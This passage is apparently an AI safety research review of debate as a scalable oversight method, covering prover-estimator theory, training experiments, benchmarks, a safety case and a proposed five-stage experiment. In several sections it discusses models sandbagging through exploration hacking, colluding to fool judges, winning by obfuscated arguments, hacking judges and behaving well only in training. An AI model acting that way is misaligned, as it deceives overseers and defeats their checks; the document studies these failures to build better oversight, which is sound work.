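1. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that the answer is yes.
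2. Alice states whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the question into subclaims, which a fixed rule combines into an answer.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims.
4. The rule turns these into a new probability for the question. If it differs from Bob's earlier one in the direction Alice predicted, she gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses.
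5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for it.
6. At the end, a human verdict on the last subclaim takes the place of Bob's new probability.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Alice's average reward in a round is

r^k × a × (new probability − old probability),

where a is 1 if she said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 otherwise. The round number k counts down to 0 and r is a fraction, so the stakes rise as the debate goes on. Alice also gets a small reward at the start, which is larger the more probability Bob gives to her answer.

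Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with ten subclaims, all of which must be true for the conclusion to hold. One is false, but neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives the conclusion a probability of 0. He then says that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be false, so each has a 90% chance of being true. These estimates are consistent, so Alice gains nothing in that round. If she picks a subclaim, says 90% is too low, and a human judges it, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average gain of zero. In the older game, where Bob had to pick the false subclaim, she would have won nine times out of ten.

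For this to work, Bob has to describe how the subclaims depend on each other. If he treated them as independent, the chance that all ten were true would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and Alice could exploit the jump from 0 to 35%.

#### Why the argument must be stable

A dishonest Bob can use the same tactic against an honest Alice. Suppose she has a correct proof with 100 steps, all of which must hold. Bob gives the conclusion a probability of 0% and each step 99%, as if exactly one step were wrong. Alice can gain only 0.01 by showing that a step is certain. The debate looks almost exactly like one in which Bob is honest and the proof is obfuscated.

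The protocol can't distinguish these cases, so it rejects both. An honest Alice can count on winning only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is changed with probability at most ε, the combined answer changes with probability at most ρε. For the 100-step proof, ρ is 100, because changing one step at random gives each step a 1% chance of being changed but always overturns the conclusion.

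Now suppose two thirds of the studies on a drug support it, and the conclusion is that most do. Overturning it would take errors in a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of those in favour, so ρ is only 4. Arguments from many pieces of uncertain evidence can be stable in this way, while long proofs usually aren't. One suggestion in the paper is to require machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and keep this kind of debate for the rest.

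This limits what we can learn about the theorem from the 2026 training experiments. Both used competition mathematics, where one wrong step can invalidate a solution. Success on such problems wouldn't show that the theorem's conditions hold, and failure wouldn't be evidence against the theorem.

#### What the theorem guarantees

The first guarantee protects an honest Alice. If she can answer every subclaim and her argument is ρ-stable, she earns on average at least

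1 / ρ^(d+1)

against any Bob, where d is the number of levels of subclaims. The second limits a dishonest Alice. For every strategy she might use, there is a Bob who holds her average payoff to

(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a margin that Bob can shrink by computing more. This holds even if her argument is unstable or obfuscated. A prover that wants the highest payoff should therefore answer correctly. A developer could also tell from Alice's payoff whether training had succeeded, if Bob really were playing well.

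That condition is demanding because the bound on Bob's computing contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. The factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof also constructs Bob using the true answers, which nobody would have in practice, so it shows that a reasonably small Bob exists but doesn't show that training will find him.

The reward for honesty can also be tiny. If ρ is 4 and there are three levels, being right every time earns 1/256, while a single verdict in the last round can change the reward by up to 1. Training would have to detect that small reward amid a lot of noise.

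The guarantee holds on average over many questions, and it assumes that Alice's strategy is fixed and Bob can adapt to it. Game theorists call the result a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds as well as possible. A July 2026 revision corrects an error in the theorem that came from the original definition of stability.

#### A simpler game with the same limit

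Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, have since removed some of these weaknesses. In their game, Alice answers the subclaims herself. Bob then either shows that her argument is too sensitive, in which case she loses, or picks a subclaim at random for the next round. He calculates the probabilities for this choice from the argument's structure and doesn't need to know which subclaims are false.

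If Alice is lying about the majority in the drug example, at least a sixth of all her answers must be false, so a random pick from the two thirds of studies she calls favourable finds a lie at least a quarter of the time. If she had claimed that 50 of 99 studies were favourable, a single error could overturn the result, and Bob would win by objecting to this sensitivity.

With d levels, Bob catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ^d. For ρ = 4 and three levels, that is at least 1 in 64, so about 190 repetitions would give him a 95% chance of catching it at least once. Each player does best by being honest on every question, not just on average, whatever the other player does.

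Li and colleagues also prove that no other rules can do fundamentally better. For a given tree of subclaims with separate human questions at the bottom, any method that can only question the human judge needs on the order of ρ^d questions. If an important problem has only unstable arguments, then better debaters or cleverer rules of this kind won't let the judge check it with few questions. Someone would have to find a more stable argument or use something beyond the judge's answers.

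### Training models on the prover-estimator game

Guan and Hou tried to train language models on prover-estimator debate, using the 2025 version. They took questions from QuALITY, and each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct. The prover broke this claim into subclaims, the estimator gave each one a probability, and the prover chose which to pursue. Stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the human judge and voted on the final claims.

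The prover and estimator were separate copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. Guan and Hou penalized the estimator by its Brier score on each subclaim, treating the stronger models' verdicts as the truth. They rewarded the prover for exposing bad estimates and for reaching correct answers. They updated the estimator at every step and the prover at every fifth step so that the estimator could keep up with the prover, as the theory recommends.

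Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its penalty fluctuated without a clear downward trend. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its outputs barely differed from the original model's. Runs with 3B and 8B models were also unsuccessful. In one transcript, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator stayed close to 50% even though it could read the story.

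Guan and Hou write that the results shouldn't count as a refutation of prover-estimator debate. But they argue that the failure is structural and not just a matter of scale, because models may not be able to learn from rewards that favour honesty in theory. They may be right, but this experiment can't show it, because the theorem assumes sensible subclaims, an estimator that responds well to the prover, and reliable final judgements, and the experiment had none of these. Their abstract also describes agents that exploit the estimator's weaknesses, which is hard to reconcile with a prover that hardly changed.

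The reward also differed from the one in the theorem, where the estimator loses what the prover gains. Guan and Hou instead trained the estimator on labels for the subclaims. These should have been easier to learn from, but a developer wouldn't have them on hard questions. Training still failed, which suggests that small models lack the basic skills for the game but gives little evidence about what more capable models would learn.

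Guan and Hou's experiment didn't test obfuscation. They kept the debates short to save computing and didn't build any arguments with hidden flaws. Training the 8B model for 120 steps took four days, which suggests why nobody has yet run the deep debates that the theory is about.

### Comparing the rewards for truth and lies

Theorems about debate concern incentives, so a test could measure those directly. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose the agent score difference:

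ASD = log p_T − log p_F.

Here p_T is the judge's probability for the true answer when the model argues for it, and p_F is the judge's probability for the false answer when the model argues for that. If p_T is 0.8 and p_F is 0.6, the score is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. A positive score means the model is more convincing when it argues for the true answer.

A judge who believes whatever the model says can be accurate if the model is usually right, but the agent score difference will be 0, because the judge would believe the model just as readily if the model lied. In a debate with simultaneous speeches and identical debaters, the judge reads the same text whichever side is being scored, so the agent score difference adds no information beyond the judge's score. The measure is most useful for comparing debate with methods that have only one adviser.

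Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried it on 100 school arithmetic problems, each with a plausible wrong answer. GPT-4o mini was the judge, and the debaters were stronger models, some of which had a calculator. The study used a version of the score that runs from −2 to 2.

| What the judge had | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 1.24 |
| One argument, with no chance to ask questions | 1.23 |
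| Assigned consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |

Debate did far better than consultancy but only slightly better than a judge with no help. The second gain is equivalent to raising the judge's average probability for the right answer from about 81% to between 84% and 86%, a modest result from only 100 questions. Consultancy did so badly because the judge believed almost any consultant it could question, much as in earlier experiments.

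The score matches the theory more closely than accuracy does, because it compares the reward a model would get for being honest with the reward it would get for lying. The same comparison determined whether a harsh judge could still teach a proposer. But the lying models were only instructed to argue for a wrong answer, not trained to do it well. The average can also hide questions on which lying is rewarded more than honesty, and a model trained on the reward could learn to recognise them. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at the worst scores as well, since a capable system might need only one successful lie to cause serious harm.

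### What an accuracy test leaves open

Even a model that gave correct answers throughout training might not be safe to use. In their sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use, Buhl and colleagues set out what else a developer would have to show. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours at a time in a data centre with no outside connection, then sends out a report.

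The argument has four main claims. The first is that training has taught the model to play the debate game well. The second is that playing well means giving correct answers, apart from a small share of errors. The third is that this share stays small while the model is in use. The fourth is that the remaining errors can't add up to a disaster. Most experiments test only part of the second claim.

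To support the first claim, a developer has to show that training stopped because neither side could do better. A plateau in the reward isn't enough, since training can get stuck. The developer must also rule out exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids winning strategies. Brown, Kirch and colleagues found in 2026 that weak judges and long debates can make deliberate underperformance slower to remove. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a model has explored its options properly.

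The second claim requires a debate along one path to give the same result as judging the whole tree of arguments. Obfuscated arguments and stability both affect whether it does. The claim also requires that judging the whole tree lead to the truth, which it might not if the judge makes systematic errors, or if the model used to imitate human judges during training does so inaccurately.

Some truths may also be hard to argue for step by step. An experienced researcher may sense that a project will fail but be unable to break that judgement into smaller claims. Judges can also accept a false conclusion if a word changes meaning from one subclaim to the next, because they see only the last subclaim. Cross-examination is meant to catch this, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it.

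The third claim concerns how the model behaves in new situations, including the possibility that it behaves well only during training. Buhl and colleagues would continue the debates and retraining while the system is in use. The fourth claim depends on which answers are wrong. A model that is wrong once in a thousand answers could be harmless if its errors are random, but dangerous if it makes them only on the answers that matter most. The safety case therefore assumes that every remaining error does as much damage as possible, and limits what the system is allowed to do.

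The table sets these assumptions beside results that would support them and the evidence so far.

| Assumption | What we should observe if it holds | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty has an advantage under equal training | Honest debaters win more often, and their lead lasts as both sides improve | Self-play made a judge more accurate in the hidden-story experiment by Arnesen and colleagues; evidence is thin when the judge sees everything |
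| The advantage survives a best response | An honest debater still wins after a liar has trained against it until it stops improving | Kenton and colleagues matched players from nearby stages of training, which is a milder test |
| Honesty is affordable | The honest side needs only modestly more computing than the liar | Proofs for some classes of problem; no direct measurement with language models |
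| Debaters can't win by obfuscation | Honest debaters win even when they know an answer is wrong but can't locate the flaw | Barnes and Christiano built arguments that defeat the older rules; Guan and Hou did not test the newer ones |
| Useful arguments are stable | A few random errors in the subclaims rarely change the conclusion | True by calculation for a clear majority of studies and false for long chains of reasoning; unmeasured in real debates |
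| Training reaches an equilibrium | Further training of either side against a frozen opponent gains almost nothing | Both sides levelled off in the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues; Guan and Hou saw little learning |
| The model explores its options | Searches for better strategies find none that the model had been avoiding | No reliable method yet, according to Buhl and colleagues |
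| The judge is reliable where debates end | Accuracy on the final disputed point stays high after debaters have trained against the judge | Mixed: Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found judges making logical errors even when a debater had pointed out the flaw |
| Good behaviour continues in use | Error rates stay low on new tasks, and errors don't cluster where they do most harm | Untested for models trained by debate outside the subjects they trained on |

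## What experiment would decide the question

The main debate experiments differ in so many ways at once that it is hard to compare their results.

| Experiment | Gap | Who picks the sides | Judge | Baseline | Optimisation | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues, digits | Information | Experimenter | Image classifier | Random pixels | Search against the judge | Judge accuracy | 88.9% against 59.4% |
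| Parrish and colleagues, two studies | Limited reading time | Experimenter | People | Same material without arguments | None | Judge accuracy | No effect |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Information | Experimenter | People | Assigned consultancy | None | Judge accuracy | 84% against 74% |
| Khan and colleagues | Information | Experimenter | People and models | Direct answering, assigned consultancy | Best-of-16 | Judge accuracy | People: 88% against 60% and 78% |
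| Arnesen and colleagues | Information | Experimenter | Fine-tuned model | Three kinds of consultancy | Self-play training | Judge accuracy | 77% against 68% to 75% |
| Kenton, Siegel and colleagues | Information in some tasks, capability in others | Experimenter, or the debater by relabelling | Models | Direct answering, assigned and open consultancy | Best-of-4 | Judge accuracy | Beats assigned consultancy; about level with direct answering when the judge sees everything |
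| Rahman and colleagues | Knowledge | Experimenter | People with strong opinions | Assigned consultancy | None | Judge accuracy | 70.1% against 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | Knowledge | Experimenter | People and models | Answers before the debate, assigned consultancy | None | Judge accuracy | People gain about ten points; most models gain little or nothing |
| Elasky and colleagues | Capability | Proposer and critic | Models | Open consultancy, answer alone | None | Macro-F1 | Gains in three of five pairs |
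| Arcadia Alignment | Capability | Proposer; critic must attack | Model | Judge alone, extra thinking | Best-of-10 | Proposer accuracy | Beats extra thinking on programming and puzzles, not on proofs |
| MATS team | Capability | Proposer; critic paid to attack | Model | Consultancy, true answers | Reinforcement learning | Proposer and judge accuracy | Proposer improves, judge gets worse |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | Capability | Proposer; critic paid to attack | Model | Judge alone, true answers | Reinforcement learning | Proposer accuracy | 74.7% against 72.6% at the peak |

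Until 2026, every gain of ten points or more in this table came from an experiment that hid material from the judge or used assigned consultancy as a baseline. When Kenton, Siegel and colleagues removed both advantages, the gain almost disappeared. The type of gap and the baseline are therefore enough to explain most of the conflict among the early results. Both factors also fit the two null results from Parrish and colleagues, whose judges could look at the story.

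It is unclear why Elasky and colleagues found gains over open consultancy when Kenton, Siegel and colleagues had found none. The newer study used models two years newer, had them write answers instead of choosing between two, let the critic agree, and ran new debates instead of relabelling old ones. Any of these changes could explain the different result. The choice of score probably doesn't explain it, because plain accuracy rose too.

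Researchers have varied a few features while holding the rest constant, including the number of rounds, the turn order and whether the judge can ask questions. No experiment in the table has done the same for these:

- **The critic's freedom to agree.** Some critics may endorse an answer and others must attack it, but nobody has compared the two rules with the same models and questions.
- **Selection or training.** Best-of-n and reinforcement learning have never had the same judge, debaters and questions.
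- **The judge during training.** Only models have judged the debates that trained other models.
- **The subject.** Both teams that trained a proposer used competition mathematics.
- **The speed of training.** Debate runs had a lower learning rate than their baseline, so stability and slowness are hard to separate.

The five-stage experiment below combines steps that researchers have already proposed, credited by name, with steps added for this report. The order and the criteria for failure are also additions.

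### Stage 1: check the critic

The experiment would begin with the audit that Elasky and colleagues proposed, to see whether the critic classifies answers better than the judge does alone. It should cover several pairs of models that differ in how much better the critic is than the judge, including some pairs in which the critic is no better. The experimenter should publish predictions in advance.

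Because training may make a critic less honest, a second audit should use a critic that attacks every answer. Suppose a judge with no critic accepts 85% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones, a difference of 40 points. With an honest critic it accepts 88% and 20%, a difference of 68. With a hostile critic it accepts 50% and 15%, a difference of 35. The judge rejects the most wrong answers with the hostile critic, but it also rejects so many right ones that the difference is smaller than with no critic, which makes its verdict a worse reward for training.

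The audit should also cover a series of increasingly strong proposers with the same judge. The critic is usually a copy of the proposer, and as the model improves, its remaining mistakes may be mostly ones that the copy also misses.

If the critic in a pair has no lead, that is evidence only against using debate with that pair. The evidence against debate would be much broader if critics with large leads failed to help their judges, if the lead disappeared as proposers got stronger, or if hostile critics usually made judges worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

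### Stage 2: compare debate with cheaper methods

The experiment must include arms for direct answering, the answer alone, open consultancy (which Fabien Roger proposed) and open debate. Every arm should start from the same proposer answers, so that the arms differ only in what happens next.

The experiment also needs an arm that uses as much extra computation as the debate, but without debating. The two arms should match in token cost, not just token count, since a stronger model usually costs more to run. Suppose a debate uses 60,000 tokens, and the debaters write 40,000 of them at four times the judge's cost per token. The debate then costs as much as 180,000 tokens from the judge. The judge could use that budget to think for longer, or to give many independent verdicts and take the majority. Arcadia Alignment gave extra thinking to the proposer, and the experiment should try both.

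Another arm should test an alternative to debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) have two advisers with different answers work together to find the premise or step on which they disagree. Each adviser then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. The exchange ends when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker judge reads it. In the debates Jiang and colleagues ran for comparison, each adviser had to defend its first answer throughout.

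They tested both methods on 620 expert-level questions on which exactly one of the two advisers was right at the start.

| What the judge had | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Question only | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two independent advisers | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

Debate's apparent 30-point gain in accuracy over direct answering could have come entirely from narrowing the judge's options to the two advisers' answers. A judge who chose between those answers by tossing a coin would have scored 50%. This is one of the clearest negative results for prompted debate, and the advisers' mistakes were genuine.

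The result for disagreement resolution is also less impressive than it looks. The adviser that was right more often scored 64.6% alone. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the advisers agreed on more than 96% of questions, and the judge accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. The judge therefore supervised almost nothing, and the method worked to the extent that the advisers corrected each other. Jiang and colleagues assume that advisers are generally honest, and they did not train any models. If this judge's approval became a reward, two models could earn it almost every time by agreeing on any answer.

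The experiment should still include disagreement resolution, because it may work better than debate while models are honest. It should also use several judges of different strengths, since Jiang and colleagues found that disagreement resolution helped most when the judge was weakest. With stronger judges and one of the two pairs of advisers, debate was about three points ahead.

Debate fails this stage if a method that uses fewer resources does as well. That result would be strong evidence against using live debates to help people make decisions, but weaker evidence against training with debate, because debaters may improve when training rewards them for it.

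### Stage 3: train every arm equally

Training should start from one model and use one judge, one set of questions and one computing budget. The arms are:

1. the judge reads only the answer;
2. the same, with the learning rate and number of proposer updates used for debate;
3. the same, with the extra budget spent on more verdicts per answer;
4. open consultancy;
5. debate with a frozen critic;
6. debate with a critic that trains alongside the proposer;
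7. disagreement resolution;
8. training on true answers, as the ceiling.

Each arm should also get the same number of trial runs for improving its prompts and settings, unlike in the MATS experiment.

At regular intervals, the experimenter tests the model on new questions and records the proposer's accuracy and how often the judge accepts right answers and wrong ones. Plotting accuracy against training steps would favour the arm that learns most slowly, because that arm would also be slow to learn judge hacking. Plotting accuracy against the proposer's reward reduces this bias. If both arms follow the same curve and debate moves along it more slowly, debate has only delayed the harm from judge hacking.

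The experimenter must also choose a stopping rule for training that can be applied without the answer key, such as stopping after a fixed number of steps or when the reward levels off.

Kenton and colleagues point out that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try as hard as they can to win. Already misaligned models could collude to fool the judge. The researchers expect to start with models that are not misaligned enough to do this, and to train them in a way that discourages it. An additional test would freeze the trained proposer and train a new critic against it, preferably one built from another developer's model. If the new critic quickly exposed errors that the old one had stopped mentioning, the original pair had stopped competing fully, deliberately or not.

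Debate fails this stage if its proposer is no more accurate at the stopping point than the best proposer trained without an opponent. It also fails if its only advantage disappears when the baseline trains at the same speed. A fall in judge accuracy alone wouldn't fail it, since a proposer can learn from a judge that has become too harsh.

### Stage 4: repeat the test with people

Researchers disagree about what people would do in a working system. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about a research agenda, puts human-moderated debate between AIs at the centre, with the goal that every answer people rely on should ultimately rest on something a human fully understood. Kenton and colleagues expect current AI systems to judge the next generation while people design the rules and audit the results, because a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens,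 far too many for a person to read during training.

Evidence about human judges matters under either plan, because an auditor who can't follow the debates can't tell whether the rules are working. This test doesn't require people to supply the reward. The experimenter can save the models from the beginning, middle and end of Stage 3 and have people judge their debates. Each person should see the methods in random order, never see the same question twice, and answer each question both before and after the exchange.

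The saved models will have learned to persuade a model judge, and Khan and colleagues found signs that different things persuade people and models. One training run should therefore use a judge that imitates human verdicts, as Arnesen and colleagues' judge did. Otherwise, people might resist the debaters' tricks only because the debaters developed them to persuade a model.

The worst result for debate would be if people became less accurate as training continued while the model judge's accuracy stayed level. The developer's measurements would then show no problem even as the debates misled people more. Debate would also fail if people were no more accurate with it than with open consultancy.

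### Stage 5: move to tasks with no answer key

In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael gives the example of a long report on public policy or scientific experimentation. Such a report has no answer key, so the experimenter needs another standard for assessing it.

Experts who take no part in the training could do the grading, as in the sandwiching design that Bowman and colleagues developed. Kenton and colleagues suggest training with small models and withholding a more powerful judge, whose verdicts would stand in for the truth. The withheld judge is much cheaper than experts and can assess every saved model, but it may share the weaknesses of the judge used in training, especially if the same company built both. Experts should therefore also grade a random sample of the same reports, and nobody should use the withheld judge to choose prompts or settings.

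Random errors in the standard make real differences look smaller. If the standard is wrong a fraction e of the time, regardless of the method, then

measured accuracy = e + (1 − 2e) × true accuracy.

With e at 10%, true accuracies of 70% and 75% appear as 66% and 70%. Errors that follow a pattern are worse, because a proposer that learned to sound authoritative might impress both judges and make the experiment look successful.

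Experimenters can avoid some of this by planting known flaws in good work and checking whether the judge finds them. Yudelson, Oza and colleagues ran this kind of test on research code in *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (November 2026) and found little or no benefit from debate over a lone judge.

Debate fails this stage if experts who don't know which method produced each report rate the debate-trained model's reports no higher than those from the best simpler method. A growing gap between the training judge's approval and the experts' ratings would be a more serious failure, because it would mean judge hacking had returned on the tasks where developers are least able to notice it.

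### How many judgements it would take

Suppose one method gives 70% accuracy and another gives 75%. Experimenters usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, and accept a 5% chance of reporting one when none exists. The number of independent judgements needed for each method is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. Here that is 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.1875) / 0.0025, or about 1,250.

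Judgements of the same question aren't independent, because an easy question is easy for nearly everyone. If each question gets m judgements and their correlation is ρ, the experiment needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many judgements as it would if they were independent. With ten judgements per question and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7, and each method needs about 4,600 judgements.

| Judgements per question | Questions per method | Judgements per method |
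|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| 2 | 813 | 1,625 |
| 5 | 550 | 2,750 |
| 10 | 463 | 4,625 |
| 50 | 393 | 19,625 |

Extra judgements of the same questions soon stop helping. At this correlation, the experiment needs at least 375 questions (0.3 × 1,250), however many people judge each one. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 evaluation tasks, which is too few.

The experiment needs considerably fewer questions and judgements if both methods use the same questions, because differences in difficulty then largely cancel out. If a question's difficulty under one method has a correlation of 0.8 with its difficulty under the other, an experiment with ten judgements per question would need only about 160 questions, or 1,600 judgements per method. The experimenter would have to estimate both correlations in a pilot.

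Even so, testing people on three methods at three points in training would take about 14,400 judgements. At 15 minutes each, that is 3,600 hours of work.

Two of the stages need more judgements than the basic calculation suggests. In Stage 2, debate has to beat several alternatives. If it were five points better than each of four alternatives, and the comparisons were independent, an 80% chance of detecting each difference would give only a 41% chance of detecting all four. Raising the chance for each comparison to 95% would require about 2,070 independent judgements per method.

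In Stage 3, the number of training runs matters as well as the number of questions, because two runs that differ only in their random seed can end at different accuracies. Detecting a two-point difference takes about six runs per method if the final accuracies of such runs have a standard deviation of one point, and about 17 if the standard deviation is two points. Kenton and colleagues had fewer than six runs for either method.

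A null result also needs enough data before it counts against debate. With 1,250 independent judgements per method, the 95% interval extends about 3.5 points on either side of the measured difference, so a measured gain of one point would rule out a true gain of five. In a study a tenth of that size, the interval would extend about 11 points either way, and the same measurement would not rule out even a ten-point gain.

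### Debaters far beyond their judge

All five stages use existing models, with judges that are only somewhat less capable than the debaters. Developers want to know what happens when the gap is much larger.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to answer this by fitting curves. They measured general ability by Chatbot Arena ratings, which are based on users' choices between two models' answers. Thirteen models served as both judges and debaters on 20 questions from each of four collections, and received a separate Elo rating for each role. On three collections, more capable models were better judges, while debater ratings stayed roughly flat. On the fourth, BoolQ, both ratings were mostly flat.

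Engels and colleagues call this promising because more generally capable judges did better and stronger debaters were not harder to judge. But stronger debaters didn't clearly help judges either, unlike in the hidden-story experiments of Khan and colleagues. With 20 questions per collection, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

They then used the fitted lines to estimate what would happen with larger gaps. They considered a chain in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. Oversight must succeed at every step, so the probabilities multiply. If each of five steps succeeds 90% of the time, the whole chain succeeds 59% of the time. For an overall gap of 400 rating points and the best number of steps, they estimate that oversight by debate succeeds 51.7% of the time. Their estimates for three other oversight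 games range from 9.4% to 13.5%.

Debate's figure is higher than the other games' mainly because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, while a random player almost never wins the other games. At 51.7%, the judge is barely more accurate than chance.

The estimate is also an extrapolation. The strongest and weakest models were only 274 points apart, a gap at which users would prefer the stronger model's answer about 83% of the time, compared with about 91% at 400 points. The estimate assumes that the lines stay straight beyond the data, although Engels and colleagues expect ability at any game to level off at both ends. The debaters also had not been trained to win. The 51.7% is therefore a reason to test larger gaps, but a poor forecast of what trained debaters would do.

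Researchers could make better use of such curves by testing their predictions. They could fit a curve to Stage 3 results at small gaps, publish its prediction for a larger gap, and then train models at that gap. Several successful predictions would give some reason to trust the next one. If the curve failed within the range researchers can test, nobody should rely on it outside that range.

The questions would also have to get harder as the models improve. Barnes and Christiano suggest that debate may let people verify arguments too large for them to understand alone, but that these arguments may still have to be small relative to the computation used in training. If so, results on short arguments could look excellent even though debate would fail on a decision that needs a much longer one. Varying argument length separately from the debaters' ability would show whether such a limit is near.

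How much all this could establish depends partly on what one expects of superhuman systems. In August 2026, Irving debated scalable oversight at the ILIAD III conference with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superhuman AI could be catastrophic. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) reports that Yudkowsky began by suggesting that neither current human institutions nor anything close to them could achieve superalignment, the alignment of AI systems far more capable than people. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

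That disagreement affects how to read a success in the five stages. Someone who expects the difficulty to grow gradually can treat steady results across widening gaps as evidence about the next gap, but someone who expects new kinds of failure once a system far surpasses its judge can accept those results and still doubt the method. More data from small gaps won't settle the disagreement. Still, an unexpected failure at a moderate gap should worry the first person, and a long run of correct predictions should reassure the second a little.

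Buhl and colleagues require theoretical guarantees as well as experiments to cover the difference, and even then their safety argument applies only to low-stakes uses, in which no single mistake is a disaster. A failure in the staged experiment could rule out a particular form of debate fairly quickly, but after a success, researchers would still need to establish those guarantees before relying on that form to supervise a far more capable system.
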